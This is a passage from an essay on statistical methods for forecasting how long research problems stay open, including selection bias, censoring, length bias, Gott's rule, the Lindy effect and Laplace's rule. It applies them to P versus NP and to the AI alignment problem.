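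The overall bias probably runs in different directions in different fields. Mathematicians keep talking about a precise question while it is open, so the famous problems in mathematics tend to be ones that stayed open for a long time. In engineering, people mainly remember the large projects that succeeded. Chris Olah's difficulty scale includes both kinds of case, since the steam engine and Apollo are on it as achievements and P versus NP is on it because nobody has solved it. Someone who compares alignment only with engineering projects may therefore be too optimistic about whether it will be solved at all, while someone who uses only mathematical problems may be too pessimistic about how long it will take.

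### Ways to draw up a list

Forecasters can reduce these biases by changing how they find their cases. None of the usual methods gives a complete list.

| Source of the cases | Advantage | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Quick, and the cases are familiar | Most problems that were solved quickly or abandoned |
| An encyclopedia | Other people can check the choice | Anything earlier compilers thought too minor |
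| A list published before the outcomes were known | Failures and quick successes both stay on it | Problems solved before the list, and those its compiler found dull |
| A random draw from old papers | Fame plays almost no part | Problems nobody published, and solutions nobody can trace |

Taking problems from an encyclopedia is only a modest improvement on listing them from memory. The forecaster should at least avoid pages that list only unsolved problems, because editors remove each problem once someone solves it. Such a page can show how long the remaining problems have been open, but not how long problems usually stay open.

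Lists published in advance are much better, provided the forecaster keeps every entry. By the end of 1910, mathematicians had settled Hilbert's third problem, one part of the eighteenth, and one version of the twenty-first. Even if all three count as solved, that is 13% of the 23 within ten years. The fourth and twenty-third are so vague that most mathematicians doubt anyone could ever settle them, so a forecaster has to decide whether to count them as unsolved or leave them out. The 13% would be a poor estimate for research problems in general, because a leading mathematician chose these problems as important enough to set for his colleagues.

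A recent list has the same strength and limit. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selects 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, choosing those that seemed most difficult and interesting. The research group Epoch AI (2026) has since counted 17 as solved. Because the list was fixed beforehand, the other 51 stay in the calculation, whereas a list of notable results drawn up next year might omit them.

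Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection of 68 problems "very personal and subjective". Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a single new insight might settle all seven, so a forecaster who treats the 68 as independent cases will be too confident.

A list of open problems also leaves out problems that have been solved, even if its compiler ignores fame. In the example population, a complete list of the problems still open ten years after being posed has 289 entries, 63% of them hard, compared with 20% of the original population.

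To avoid favouring famous problems, the forecaster can go back to when problems were posed, for example by choosing journals and years at random, writing down every question asked in them, and tracing what happened to each. The forecaster has to decide which questions qualify before looking at the outcomes. Bloom usually requires that a problem be understandable and interesting on its own, which excludes a passing "can this be improved?" at the end of a technical proof. A rule like this also works for old papers because it doesn't depend on whether anyone solved the problem.

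Prize money can reflect how long a problem stayed open as well as how hard it seemed at the time. Erdős sometimes gave different amounts for the same problem, and in those cases Bloom's site shows the highest one on record. He had more chances to name a higher figure for a problem that stayed open longer, so the forecaster should use his first offer instead.

Tracing the outcomes used to be the main obstacle. Problem #339 comes from a 100-page paper that contains many other problems. Roughly 700 later works cite that paper, and checking them all by hand would take a very long time. Sawhney and Sellke report that GPT-5 Pro found the solution on their first query, from a screenshot of the problem's web page. A failed search is still only what they call a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. Even a very good search will miss problems that companies worked on privately and attempts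 that nobody wrote up. This gap is serious for comparisons with alignment, because companies do much of the alignment work.

A forecaster without the time to build a large random sample of problems can use a small one to correct a list of famous problems. Suppose that 35 of 50 randomly drawn problems were solved within ten years, compared with 5 of 100 famous ones. The odds of a solution within ten years are then 35 to 15 (2.33) in the random sample and 5 to 95 (0.053) in the famous one. The ratio of these odds is about 44, so a problem that lasted more than ten years was about 44 times as likely to become famous as one solved sooner. The forecaster can then give each quickly solved famous problem 44 times the weight of the others when estimating something the random sample is too small to estimate well, such as how often problems last more than a century. The figure of 44 is rough because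 it depends on only five quick solutions among the famous problems.

Alignment is famous largely because of the harm a failure could cause, and people would talk about it even if someone were going to solve it next year. The famous problems in the example population became famous by outlasting many attempts to solve them, so alignment's fame is not a good reason to compare it with them. A famous problem in that population has a 60% chance of being hard, while a problem picked at random has a 20% chance. The higher figure would suit alignment if it had become famous in the same way. The years alignment has stayed open are evidence that it is hard, but a forecaster should count them only once, based on the problem's actual age, and not again because it is famous.

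## Estimating how long problems last from incomplete records

Even a fair list of problems leaves a forecaster with gaps. Some of the problems are still open, so nobody knows how long they will last, and others were over before anyone began keeping records. In the example population, 800 easy problems last 5 years on average and 200 hard ones last 100, so the true average is 24 years. Three common ways of collecting durations give very different answers:

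| Problems the forecaster averages | Average duration | Share that are hard |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 24 years | 20% |
| Only those solved within 50 years | 6.6 years | 9% |
| Only those open on a given day | 168 years | 83% |
| Only those still open after 20 years, when recording began | 112 years | 92% |

### Leaving out the open problems

Suppose someone poses all 1,000 problems at once and a forecaster looks at them 50 years later. Researchers have solved nearly all the easy problems and 79 of the hard ones, and 121 problems are still open. The 79 solved hard problems took only 23 years on average, because any problem that needs more than 50 years is still open. The average for all the solved problems is 6.6 years, just over a quarter of the true average for all 1,000.

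Counting the open problems as if they had ended today helps only a little. Each then counts as 50 years, which raises the average to 12 years. Statisticians call these durations censored, meaning the forecaster knows only that each problem has lasted at least 50 years.

*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. Sixteen of them took a median of about 20 years to prove after they were posed, ranging from 3 years for the epsilon conjecture to 98 for the Poincaré conjecture. The list includes the Dinitz conjecture, which was posed in 1979 and proved in 1994, but it can't include P versus NP, which is older, because that problem is still unsolved.

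### Sampling whatever is open today

Suppose that people have posed 8 easy and 2 hard problems every year for centuries, and that easy problems stay open for 5 years and hard ones for 100. On any given day, about 8 × 5 = 40 easy problems and 2 × 100 = 200 hard ones are open. Hard problems make up 20% of the problems people pose but 83% of the open ones.

This is length bias. A problem that lasts 100 years is open on 20 times as many days as one that lasts 5, so a survey on a random day is 20 times as likely to find it. If *f*(*t*) is the density of durations among all problems and *μ* is their average, the density among the problems open on a given day is

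*t* · *f*(*t*) / *μ*

Dividing by *μ* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average of the new distribution is the original distribution's average of *t*² divided by *μ*. For an exponential distribution with average *m*, the average of *t*² is 2*m*². The example population gives 0.8 × 2 × 5² + 0.2 × 2 × 100² = 4,040, and 4,040 / 24 is about 168 years. On the day of the survey, these problems have been open for an average of 84 years and will remain open for an average of 84 more. The median rises by a larger factor than the average, from just under 5 years to about 138.

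A forecaster who knows the final durations can correct the bias by weighting each problem by 1/*t*, where *t* is its duration. Suppose three problems open today will last 5, 50 and 100 years. Their plain average is about 52 years, but the weighted average is 3 / (1/5 + 1/50 + 1/100), or about 13 years. In practice, nobody knows how long a problem that is still open will last.

The figure of 168 years also depends on new problems appearing at a constant rate. If that rate grows by 2% a year, more of the open problems are young, and the average falls to about 90 years, which is still almost four times the true average.

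### Starting the record late

A forecaster may also depend on a catalogue that someone else began after people had solved many of the problems. If the compiler starts 20 years after the 1,000 problems were posed and lists only the open ones, the catalogue contains 15 easy problems and 164 hard ones. Their average duration is 112 years, even if the compiler follows every one to its solution and gets every date right.

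Statisticians call a problem truncated if it is missing from the list altogether, and censored if it is listed but not yet solved, so its full duration is unknown. Length bias is the type of truncation that occurs when problems arise at a steady rate and the compiler lists only those open on a given day.

The usual correction is to count a problem only from the age at which it entered the record. For example, a problem posed in 1900, recorded in 1930 and solved in 1940 contributes ten years of observation, from age 30 to age 40. It can't be used to estimate how often problems are solved in their first 30 years, because it would not be in the record if someone had solved it then.

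### The Kaplan-Meier estimator by hand

The Kaplan-Meier estimator is the standard way to use censored durations. For each age at which someone solved a problem, the forecaster calculates what share of the problems still under observation stayed unsolved past that age, then multiplies the shares together.

Take five problems. Researchers solved three of them, after 3, 8 and 40 years, and two are still open after 10 and 60 years.

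| Age | Problems under observation | Solved at this age | Estimated share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 8 years | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 40 years | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The calculation includes the problem that is still open after 10 years at ages 3 and 8, because it was unsolved at both ages. It excludes that problem at age 40, because nobody knows yet whether it will last that long. The estimated median is 40 years, the first age at which the estimated share of problems still open is half or less. Using only the solved problems gives a median of 8 years, and treating the two open problems as if they had been solved at their current ages gives 10.

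The estimate stops at 30% because the oldest problem is still open, so it gives no average duration. A forecaster who assumes a constant solution rate can estimate that rate by dividing the number of solutions by the total years of observation. The result is 3 / (3 + 8 + 10 + 40 + 60) = 3/121, or about 2.5% a year, which implies an average duration of 40 years and a median of 28. With only five problems, neither answer is very reliable, and the standard error on the 30% is about 24 percentage points.

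Small changes in the record can greatly change the result. Suppose the two oldest problems joined the list only when they were 20 years old. They no longer count at ages 3 and 8, so the share still open falls to 2/3 at age 3 and 1/3 at age 8, and the median drops from 40 years to 8. The median also drops to 8 if the problem listed as open for 60 years had been solved after 3, as happened with one of the Erdős problems on Bloom's site.

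The estimator assumes that a censored problem is as likely to be solved later as any other problem of the same age. This is reasonable when the ending is missing only because the forecaster had to stop looking, but it is wrong for abandoned work. Suppose four of ten curriculum teams quit after five years and the other six finish after eight, roughly the record that Kahneman's colleague remembered. If the forecaster enters the four as censored, the estimate will be that every team finishes by year eight. In fact 40% never finish, so the forecaster has to record quitting as a separate outcome.

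### How large length bias was in one medical study

Medical researchers have measured length bias. *A Reevaluation of the Duration of Survival after the Onset of Dementia* (Wolfson, Wolfson and colleagues, 2001) used a survey of 10,263 Canadians aged 65 or over that identified people who already had dementia. Anyone whose illness had progressed quickly was likely to have died before the survey, just as problems that were solved quickly are missing from a later list of open problems.

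The researchers worked out when each person's symptoms began, mainly from when the person first saw a doctor about memory problems, and then followed them for five years. Of the 821 people in the analysis, 180 were still alive at the end, so their survival times were censored. The median survival from onset was 6.6 years before correcting for length bias and 3.3 years after.

The 95% confidence interval was 6.2 to 7.1 years for the uncorrected estimate and 2.7 to 4.0 years for the corrected one. The narrowness of the first interval did not show that the estimate was accurate, because the interval allowed only for chance variation among the people in the sample. A larger survey of the same kind would have produced an even narrower interval around the wrong number. The uncorrected figure had looked normal because earlier studies had reported medians between 5 and 9.3 years.

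Researchers can avoid the problem by starting with healthy people and waiting for new cases. NEJM Clinician summarises a study that did this with 13,004 older people in England and Wales. Over 14 years, 438 developed dementia, and they survived for a median of 4.5 years. That is well below the uncorrected Canadian figure but above the corrected one, so the direction of the bias seems secure, but its exact size is less certain. The two groups may have differed in age, which strongly affects survival. They may also have differed in how researchers dated the onset, a difficulty that *Survival times in people with dementia* raises about studies of new cases.

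For research problems, tracing a random sample of questions from old journals comes closest to this.

### Three estimates for mathematical conjectures

Several people have tried to estimate how long mathematical conjectures stay open, and two of these attempts were made with P versus NP in mind. In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland published a forecast in *New Scientist* based on 18 solved mathematical problems. They worked out how long each had taken to solve and gave P versus NP a roughly 50% chance of being solved by 2024.

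When readers argued about the method on the magazine's website, one pointed out that Arbesman and Courtland had looked only at solved problems, which should make durations look too short. But the 18 problems were presumably also well known, and long-lasting problems tend to become famous, which should make durations look too long. Nobody can tell from 18 solved cases which error was larger.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to do better by including open problems. They took Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures, looked up when each was posed and, if settled, when, and dropped 16 whose dates they couldn't establish. That left 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 still open in January 2012. Their best simple fit was a constant solution rate of 1% a year.

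Hisano and Sornette also found signs that the list was missing many conjectures. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year. If mathematicians had never solved any, the share of open conjectures more than 50 years old would be e^(−0.02 × 50), or 37%. Solving some can only lower this share, because older ones have had more time to be solved. The open conjectures on the list were older than this limit allows, so they concluded that conjectures with shorter histories were missing. When they removed every conjecture with a recorded time below 20 years, the remaining data fitted the limit much better, apart from four very long cases. They suspect that the list severely under-represents conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to solve.

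The estimated solution rate of 1% a year depends directly on how many solved conjectures are missing from the list. A simple calculation, which is not in Hisano and Sornette's paper, shows this. If the supply of problems grows at a steady rate and the solution rate is constant, the ratio of solved to open problems settles at the solution rate divided by the growth rate. Hisano and Sornette fitted their model to 42 solved and 80 open problems. With 2% annual growth, that ratio gives a solution rate of 2% × 42/80, or 1.05% a year, very close to their result. The full list of 60 solved and 84 open problems gives 1.4%. If the list also missed another 60 solved conjectures, the rate would be 2.9% and the average duration would be 35 years instead of 100.

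Hisano and Sornette themselves thought the data were too sparse, and mathematics had changed too much, to allow a meaningful conclusion. The 2013 journal version has a more cautious title, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*.

The third estimate comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Bergal reports that the group collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, updated their status in 2020, and applied the Kaplan-Meier estimator. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely. The estimated share of conjectures still open reaches zero at the last point, 750 years, but the fit excluded that point because the spreadsheet function couldn't handle a zero.

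The Kaplan-Meier estimator accounts for conjectures that are still open, but it can't correct for those that were never listed on Wikipedia. The AI Impacts estimate is therefore probably too long for conjectures in general. It also isn't independent support for Hisano and Sornette, because both datasets came from Wikipedia.

### Putting the results in the same units

Half-lives, averages and yearly rates are easy to confuse. Bergal's summary rounds the half-life to "about 100 years", and Hisano and Sornette report an average wait of 100 years. Problems with a 100-year half-life last 44% longer on average than problems with an average wait of 100 years.

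If problems are solved at a constant rate *r* per year, the share still open after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Half the problems are solved within ln 2 / *r* years (the half-life), or about 0.693/*r*. The average duration is 1/*r* years, which is longer than the half-life because a few problems last a very long time.

| Estimate | Solution rate | Half-life | Average duration | Solved within 53 years |
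|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman and Courtland | 1.3% a year | 53 years | 76 years | 50% |
| Hisano and Sornette | 1.0% a year | 69 years | 100 years | 41% |
| AI Impacts | 0.59% a year | 117 years | 169 years | 27% |

The first row depends on a guess that Arbesman and Courtland's 50% was the share of problems solved within 53 years, the time from Cook's statement of P versus NP in 1971 to 2024. The other two rows convert the published figures directly.

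The longest average is a little over twice the shortest. This looks like decent agreement, but all three estimates describe conjectures that people remember.

A forecaster could avoid some of these difficulties by simply taking the 84 conjectures that were open in January 2012 and counting how many mathematicians solved over the next ten years. A rate of 1% a year predicts about eight solutions, and the AI Impacts rate predicts about five. The count would apply only to conjectures that were already well known and unsolved, but P versus NP was one of those. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three, so the forecaster would need a longer list or more time to tell the two rates apart.

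### The forecast for P versus NP

Hisano and Sornette gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024. They report that they combined the 1% rate with growth in the number of mathematicians. However, the constant rate alone gives exactly the same number:

1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) = 41%

This is the chance that a newly posed problem is solved within 53 years. By January 2012, P versus NP had already survived about 41 of those years, and the forecast should have allowed for that. Imagine 1,000 such problems, all posed in 1971. At 1% a year, mathematicians solve 336 of them by 2012, and 664 are still open. They solve another 75 by 2024, which brings the total to 411, or 41%. But P versus NP is known to be one of the 664, and 75 out of 664 is only 11%. The same result comes from counting just the 12 years that remained:

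1 − exp(−0.01 × 12) = 11%

The 11% figure is not in the paper. Growth in the number of mathematicians doesn't seem to explain the difference. If the solution rate had been 1% in 2012 and had then risen by 2% a year, the chance of a solution in the following 12 years would have been about 13%. If the same growth had started from 1% in 1971, the chance of a solution within 53 years would have been 61%, not 41%. Arbesman and Courtland may have made the same mistake. With a half-life of 53 years, a problem still open at the end of 2010 would have about a 17% chance of being solved in the next 14 years.

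The start date also has a limited effect on these estimates. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, point out that one could date the problem from 1956, when the logician Kurt Gödel described it in a letter to John von Neumann. At 1% a year, the earlier start raises the chance of a solution by 2024 from 41% to 49%. The 11% stays the same, because under a constant rate a problem's age does not affect its chance of being solved later.

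The constant rate was only one of four curves that Hisano and Sornette fitted. The differences in fit were too small for the data to favour any of them clearly. Their published settings give the following results, again by calculations that are not in the paper:

| Curve | Median duration | Average duration | Solved within 53 years | Solved by 2024 if open in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 years | 100 years | 41% | 11% |
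| Lognormal | 67 years | 137 years | 42% | 12% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 60 years | 72 years | 42% | 21% |
| Burr type III | 15 years | Infinite | 68% | 9% |

The average in the last row is infinite because that curve makes extremely long problems too likely for the average to converge. Depending on the curve, the same 144 cases give average durations for a conjecture from 72 years to infinity. The estimated chance of P versus NP being solved between 2012 and 2024 varies much less, from 9% to 21%, and is always far below the published 41%.

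Nobody had solved P versus NP by 2024. That outcome had an 89% chance under the corrected forecast and a 50% chance under Arbesman and Courtland's, so it favours the corrected forecast by a factor of about 1.8. This is weak evidence, and a single problem can't provide much more.

P versus NP was still open in late November, when Basu and Sabin (2026) wrote about it in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. At a constant rate of 1% a year, it would have a 10% chance of being solved in the next ten years. In about November 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were only slightly more hopeful. They expected a solution in September 2072, which corresponds to a half-life of 47 years and a rate of 1.5% a year. The same 21 people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in December 2059, but it was proved 33 years before that.

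Some experts now expect P versus NP to be solved much sooner than these rates suggest. After the AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that nobody knows whether a proof of P ≠ NP would come the next day or in a year. A day later, as Basu and Sabin report, he wrote that he felt for the first time that such a proof "is not far". If he is right, the solution rate for this problem is now many times higher than 1% a year, and analyzing the old records better would not have revealed the increase.

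## Learning from how long a problem has already been open

Alignment has been open for 25 years, counting from 2001, and P versus NP for 55. If the chance of solving a problem each year is constant and known, the problem's age is irrelevant to how much longer it will stay open, as with the forecasts for P versus NP.

But forecasters rarely know the rate. They know that some problems are easy and others hard, and each year without a solution is evidence that they are facing a hard one.

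### When easy and hard problems are mixed

Suppose a forecaster picks one problem at random from the example population of 800 easy and 200 hard problems. Before work starts, it has a 20% chance of being hard. Researchers then work on all 1,000 at full effort for 25 years, which leaves:

- 800 × e^(−25/5) = 5.4 easy problems
- 200 × e^(−25/100) = 155.8 hard problems

If the chosen problem is still open, the chance that it is hard is 155.8/161.2, or 97%.

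Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any period. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by how much more likely the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. An easy problem has a chance of e^(−*t*/5) of staying open through *t* years of work, and a hard one e^(−*t*/100), so the hard one is e^(0.19*t*) times as likely to stay open:

odds of hard to easy = (0.2 / 0.8) × e^(0.19*t*)

After 25 years the odds are 0.25 × 115.6, or about 29 to 1.

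| Years of full effort without a solution | Chance the problem is hard | Average wait still to come | Chance of a solution in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 24 years | 71% |
| 2.5 | 29% | 32 years | 64% |
| 5 | 39% | 42 years | 56% |
| 10 | 63% | 64 years | 38% |
| 25 | 97% | 97 years | 12% |

Over those 25 years, the easy problems get solved, so the average solution rate among the rest falls from 16% a year to 1.6%, even though no problem gets harder.

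How much the average wait grows depends on how different the two kinds of problem are. If hard problems lasted only 10 years on average, 25 years without a solution would raise the chance that the problem is hard to 75%, but the average wait would grow only from 6 years to 9.

### Counting effort instead of years

If researchers had worked at a tenth of the normal level, 25 calendar years would amount to 2.5 years of normal effort. The odds that the problem is hard would be 0.25 × e^(0.475), or 0.40 to 1, which is a probability of only 29%. The average wait would be 32 years if effort rose to the normal level and 322 years if it stayed at a tenth.

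Few people worked on alignment for most of its history, so the problem's age overstates how much work has gone into it. If the field grew by 20% a year, the work done over its 25 years equals only about six years at today's staffing. In the example population, using six years instead of 25 lowers the chance that the problem is hard from 97% to 44%.

But today's staffing is an arbitrary standard. The forecaster should instead use the effort that went into the problems in the reference class, which can change the answer completely. The table below assumes 10,000 person-years of work on alignment so far and uses rough staffing figures based on Dearnaley's estimates.

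| Full effort means | Years of full effort so far | Chance alignment is hard | Average work left | Time needed if the field grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people, as for P versus NP | 125 | Over 99.9% | 8,000 person-years | 3 years |
| 1,670 people, as in alignment today | 6 | 44% | 78,000 person-years | 12 years |
| 50,000 people, as in rocketry | 0.2 | 21% | 1.2 million person-years | 26 years |

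Alignment is almost certainly "hard" in the first row, yet its wait is shorter there than in any other row. A hard problem takes an average of 100 years of full effort, which is 8,000 person-years for a team of 80 and 5 million for a workforce of 50,000. The population is invented, so none of these rows is a forecast, but anyone who argues from how long alignment has been open has to say how many people worked on the problems they are comparing it with.

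Even a correct count of person-years can overstate the evidence that a problem is hard, because researchers copy each other's approaches. Erdős posed problem #1196, about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, in 1966. Nature reports that, according to several commenters, the people who tried it had all begun by restating it in terms of probability. An OpenAI model then solved it in its original terms. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski quotes Terence Tao as saying that the people who looked at one such problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Sixty years of attempts that share a first step may give little more evidence of difficulty than a single attempt.

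### Gott's random moment

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that needs nothing except a thing's age. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, restates it. Someone who observes a thing at no special moment has a 95% chance of catching it in the middle 95% of its life. If only the first fortieth has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and if only the last fortieth remains, the future is 1/39 as long. With 95% confidence, then, the remaining time lies between 1/39 and 39 times the age. More generally, the chance that the thing lasts at least *Y* times its present age longer is

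1 / (1 + *Y*)

For a 25-year-old problem, the range runs from about eight months to 975 years, with even odds of a solution within 25 years and a 29% chance within ten. For alignment, the ten-year chance depends heavily on the disputed start date. It is 12% if alignment began with Turing's 1951 talk and 59% if it began in 2019.

Gott tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his paper appeared. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his limits. The limits also held for 295 of 312 world leaders, or 94.6%. These tests are fairly easy to pass, since each upper limit is about 1,500 times the lower one.

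In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves argues that Gott's rule fails once the age is known. In 1999 he recorded the ages of 24 dogs in his department. For each of the six over ten years old, he offered Gott a bet in which Gott would win $2,000 if the dog lived to twice its age and lose $1,000 if it didn't. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance, so he could expect to win $3,000 in total. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died. Gott replies that the rule works for a random dog or for all 24 together, but not for the oldest, which are "special by definition".

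Both are right about the example population. If people pose problems at a steady rate, half of those open on a given day will last at least as long again. For a problem of known age, however, the rule can be badly wrong:

| Present age | Gott's median wait | True median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 5 years |
| 25 years | 25 years | 66 years |
| 200 years | 200 years | 69 years |

The errors cancel across the whole population, but that doesn't help someone forecasting a single problem. Caves concludes that a forecaster should take the distribution of durations they believed in beforehand and remove those shorter than the present age. Gott's rule is reasonable only if the forecaster can't identify any typical time scale for the thing being forecast.

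Gott's rule assumes that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime, so he doesn't apply it to a marriage at the wedding, where the guests have come to see the marriage begin. Similar exceptions apply to research problems. P versus NP comes to mind because it is old. People ask about alignment now because AI systems are becoming powerful, so the present is not a random moment in the problem's history.

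### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted longer to have more time remaining. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers told at Lindy's, a New York deli. Some writers use the term to mean only that the expected remaining time grows with age, as it does in the example population, while others mean that the two are equal.

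The writer Nassim Taleb explains the effect by things becoming more robust under stress. Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that uncertainty is enough to produce it. Suppose a problem has a constant solution rate, but the forecaster knows only that it lies somewhere between 0 and *K*, with every value equally likely. Averaging over the possible rates, the chance that the problem is still open after *t* years is

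(1 − e^(−*Kt*)) / (*Kt*)

This soon becomes very close to 1/(*Kt*). Doubling a problem's age then halves its chance of still being open, so the median remaining wait equals its age. The wait grows because the forecaster has learned that the problem's solution rate is probably low, not because the problem has changed.

The effect continues indefinitely only if the rate could be arbitrarily close to zero. In the example population, the lowest rate is 1% a year, so the average wait never exceeds 100 years. The average wait has no such limit for a forecaster who thinks alignment might be impossible, and each year that serious attempts fail should raise their probability that nobody will ever solve it.

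Ord also shows that the effect can survive steady improvement in the researchers' chances. If the solution rate grows in proportion to the problem's age, the median wait is still about 41% of that age. But the effect disappears if the rate grows exponentially, as alignment's workforce roughly has. If the solution rate rises by 20% a year with the number of researchers, the median wait settles at about 3.8 years, the time total effort takes to double. That figure assumes that growth continues and that a person-year of work is always equally likely to produce the solution.

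### Laplace's rule of succession

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely an unbroken run is to end on the next trial. His rule treats the trials as independent, with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumes that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

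*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

If each year is a trial, a problem that has been open for 25 years has a 10/36 (28%) chance of being solved in the next ten years. The table compares the rules for that problem.

| Rule | What it assumes | Chance of a solution in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | The rate is known to be 1% a year | 10% |
| Example population | A known mix of easy and hard problems, worked on at full effort | 12% |
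| Gott | The present is a random moment in the problem's life | 29% |
| Lindy, median wait equals age | The rate is constant but unknown, and may be near zero | 29% |
| Lindy, average wait equals age | Durations follow one particular heavy-tailed distribution | 49% |
| Laplace | Each year is an independent trial, and any chance of success was equally likely | 28% |

The three figures near 29% agree because all three rules lead to the same curve, as Ord explains, so their agreement is not extra evidence for the estimate. On this curve, the chance that a problem is still open falls in proportion to 1/age. The fourth figure, 49%, shows how much the estimate depends on whether someone who invokes the Lindy effect means the median or the average.

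None of these rules accounts for a sudden improvement in problem-solving ability. In July 2025 the Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra, had been open for 86 years, so Gott's rule gave it about a 1% chance of being settled within a year. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI model settled it in July 2026. One unlikely result proves little, but forecasters have to check separately whether the rate at which problems are solved has changed.

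### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, adapted Laplace's rule to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). His method applies to any long research effort, though he did not forecast alignment. Counting each year since 1956 as a failed trial, he found that Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure because the rule gives implausibly high probabilities at the start. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. A forecaster who starts out that optimistic stays too optimistic even after decades of failure.

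His remedy was to set the chance of success on the first trial from reference classes. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance on the next trial is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v* measures how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. With *v* = 1 and a starting chance of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. Someone who expected a project to take centuries learns little from its first few decades.

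Davidson used four reference classes to choose the starting chance:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative he thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
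| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The conjecture rate came from the AI Impacts data behind Bergal's 117-year half-life. Davidson thought these were the best data he had but doubted that proving a conjecture resembles building AGI. He noted that the conjectures were not explicitly selected for difficulty, but they were selected for being notable. His list of 11 successful technologies, which had taken a median of 75 years, also had a selection problem because it left out the fields that failed. He tried to allow for this.

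He settled on a starting chance of about 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. After adding versions that counted researchers and computing power, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. The estimates date from early 2021, and the publisher now warns that parts of the report may be outdated.

Davidson's way of counting effort bears on the 3.8-year result. He defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total work done so far, because ideas tend to get harder to find. If every person-year counted equally and the field grew exponentially, most of the probability would fall within about 20 years, which he thought far too confident. Under his definition, a field growing at a steady 20% a year completes the same number of trials each year, so its calendar age becomes informative again. Which definition suits alignment depends on whether a thousand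 person-years of work today achieve as much as the first thousand did.

### Christiano's argument that most problems are easy or impossible

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, gave a more hopeful argument from past problems in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019. He expected many randomly generated algorithm problems to be impossible. Of the possible ones, he thought many would take a year of effort, and many of the rest "10 or a hundred years". He thought few problems were possible but needed a huge effort, especially among those that can be stated cleanly. He therefore gave alignment a reasonable chance of not being very hard, and at least a one-in-three chance of having a complete solution on paper before it was needed.

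Christiano never gave a firm time limit for this argument, though people often quote it with one. Bergal (2019) summarises him as saying that many such problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible, while other summaries put the limit at 10 years. Both numbers appear in the transcript of the conversation. He also says that there are few very clean algorithm problems that society has worked on for 10 years and still finds really hard. His exception is factoring, or breaking a large number into primes, where researchers have made gradual progress for a very long time.

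Christiano also thinks early failure is weak evidence of difficulty. In his experience, people often solve a problem after about ten years of effort even though the first few attempts failed. He was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considered his approaches doomed for deep reasons, and he argued that hardly any serious candidate solutions had yet been tried and failed.

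These two claims seem to conflict. If most solvable problems take a year, several years of failure should be alarming. Davidson likewise says of his own method that a forecaster who expects a project to be either very easy or very hard should react strongly to failure. An invented set of 100 problems shows when Christiano is right. Of these, 40 are impossible, and proving that takes an average of 10 years of full effort for each. Another 30 take 1 year on average to solve, 20 take 10 years and 10 take 100. The table gives each group's share of the problems that have neither a solution nor a proof of impossibility.

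| Years of full effort | Impossible | 1-year problems | 10-year problems | 100-year problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 48% | 15% | 24% | 13% |
| 10 | 47% | 0% | 24% | 29% |
| 25 | 26% | 0% | 13% | 61% |

After one year of full effort without a solution, the chance that the problem is a 100-year one has risen only from 10% to 13%, so early failure is weak evidence of difficulty. After 25 years, the chance is 61%. Christiano stressed that few people worked on alignment in 2019, and his argument is weaker for a field that has done several times as much work.

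Christiano's argument avoids one selection effect because he asks about problems generated at random, rather than starting from famous cases such as P versus NP. But his evidence is his own recollection of problems, and he probably remembers more problems that were eventually solved than problems people quietly gave up on.

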